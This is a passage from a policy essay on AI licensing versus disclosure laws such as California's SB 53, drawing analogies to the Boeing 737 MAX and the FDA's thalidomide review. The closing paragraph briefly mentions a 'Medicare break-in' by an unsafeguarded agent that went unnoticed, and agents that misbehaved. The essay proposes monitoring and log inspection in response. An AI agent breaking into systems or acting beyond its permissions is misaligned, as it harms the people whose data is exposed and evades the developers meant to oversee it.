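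Supporters of disclosure think it is too early to require approval before release in AI. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for avoiding that requirement, so that lawmakers can write rules about demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. Brookings describes the law as a way to create the information that later policy will need. Ziosi et al. warn that hasty rules may lock in bad policy, but that waiting leaves people exposed. Waiting for a demonstrated risk makes sense when society can repair the damage, but it is a poor approach to risks such as a pandemic.

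Licensing needs reliable reports too. The aviation regulator had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before the plane's two crashes. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS, the software involved in the crashes. Airlines and passengers had therefore trusted an approval based partly on false information. Ziosi and her co-authors similarly expect governments will want to be sure a model has passed proper safety tests before they allow its release.

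The power to refuse a licence can also produce better reports. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly held up approval of thalidomide because the company's evidence of safety was inadequate, and the company kept sending more evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, but it did not go on general sale in the United States at the time. A state attorney general who can only fine an AI developer afterwards has much less leverage than Kelsey had.

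The harder problem for an AI licence is that nobody knows which test score makes a model safe enough, so a licence could give the public false confidence. Without settling on a score, a law could still require developers to secure their models' weights and to keep agents without the usual safeguards off the open internet unless somebody is monitoring them. The second duty might have prevented the Medicare break-in. A public report could not have warned Australia about it, because OpenAI hadn't noticed it. But to check compliance with either duty, an inspector would need access to the developer's systems and complete logs, including those of agents that misbehaved.
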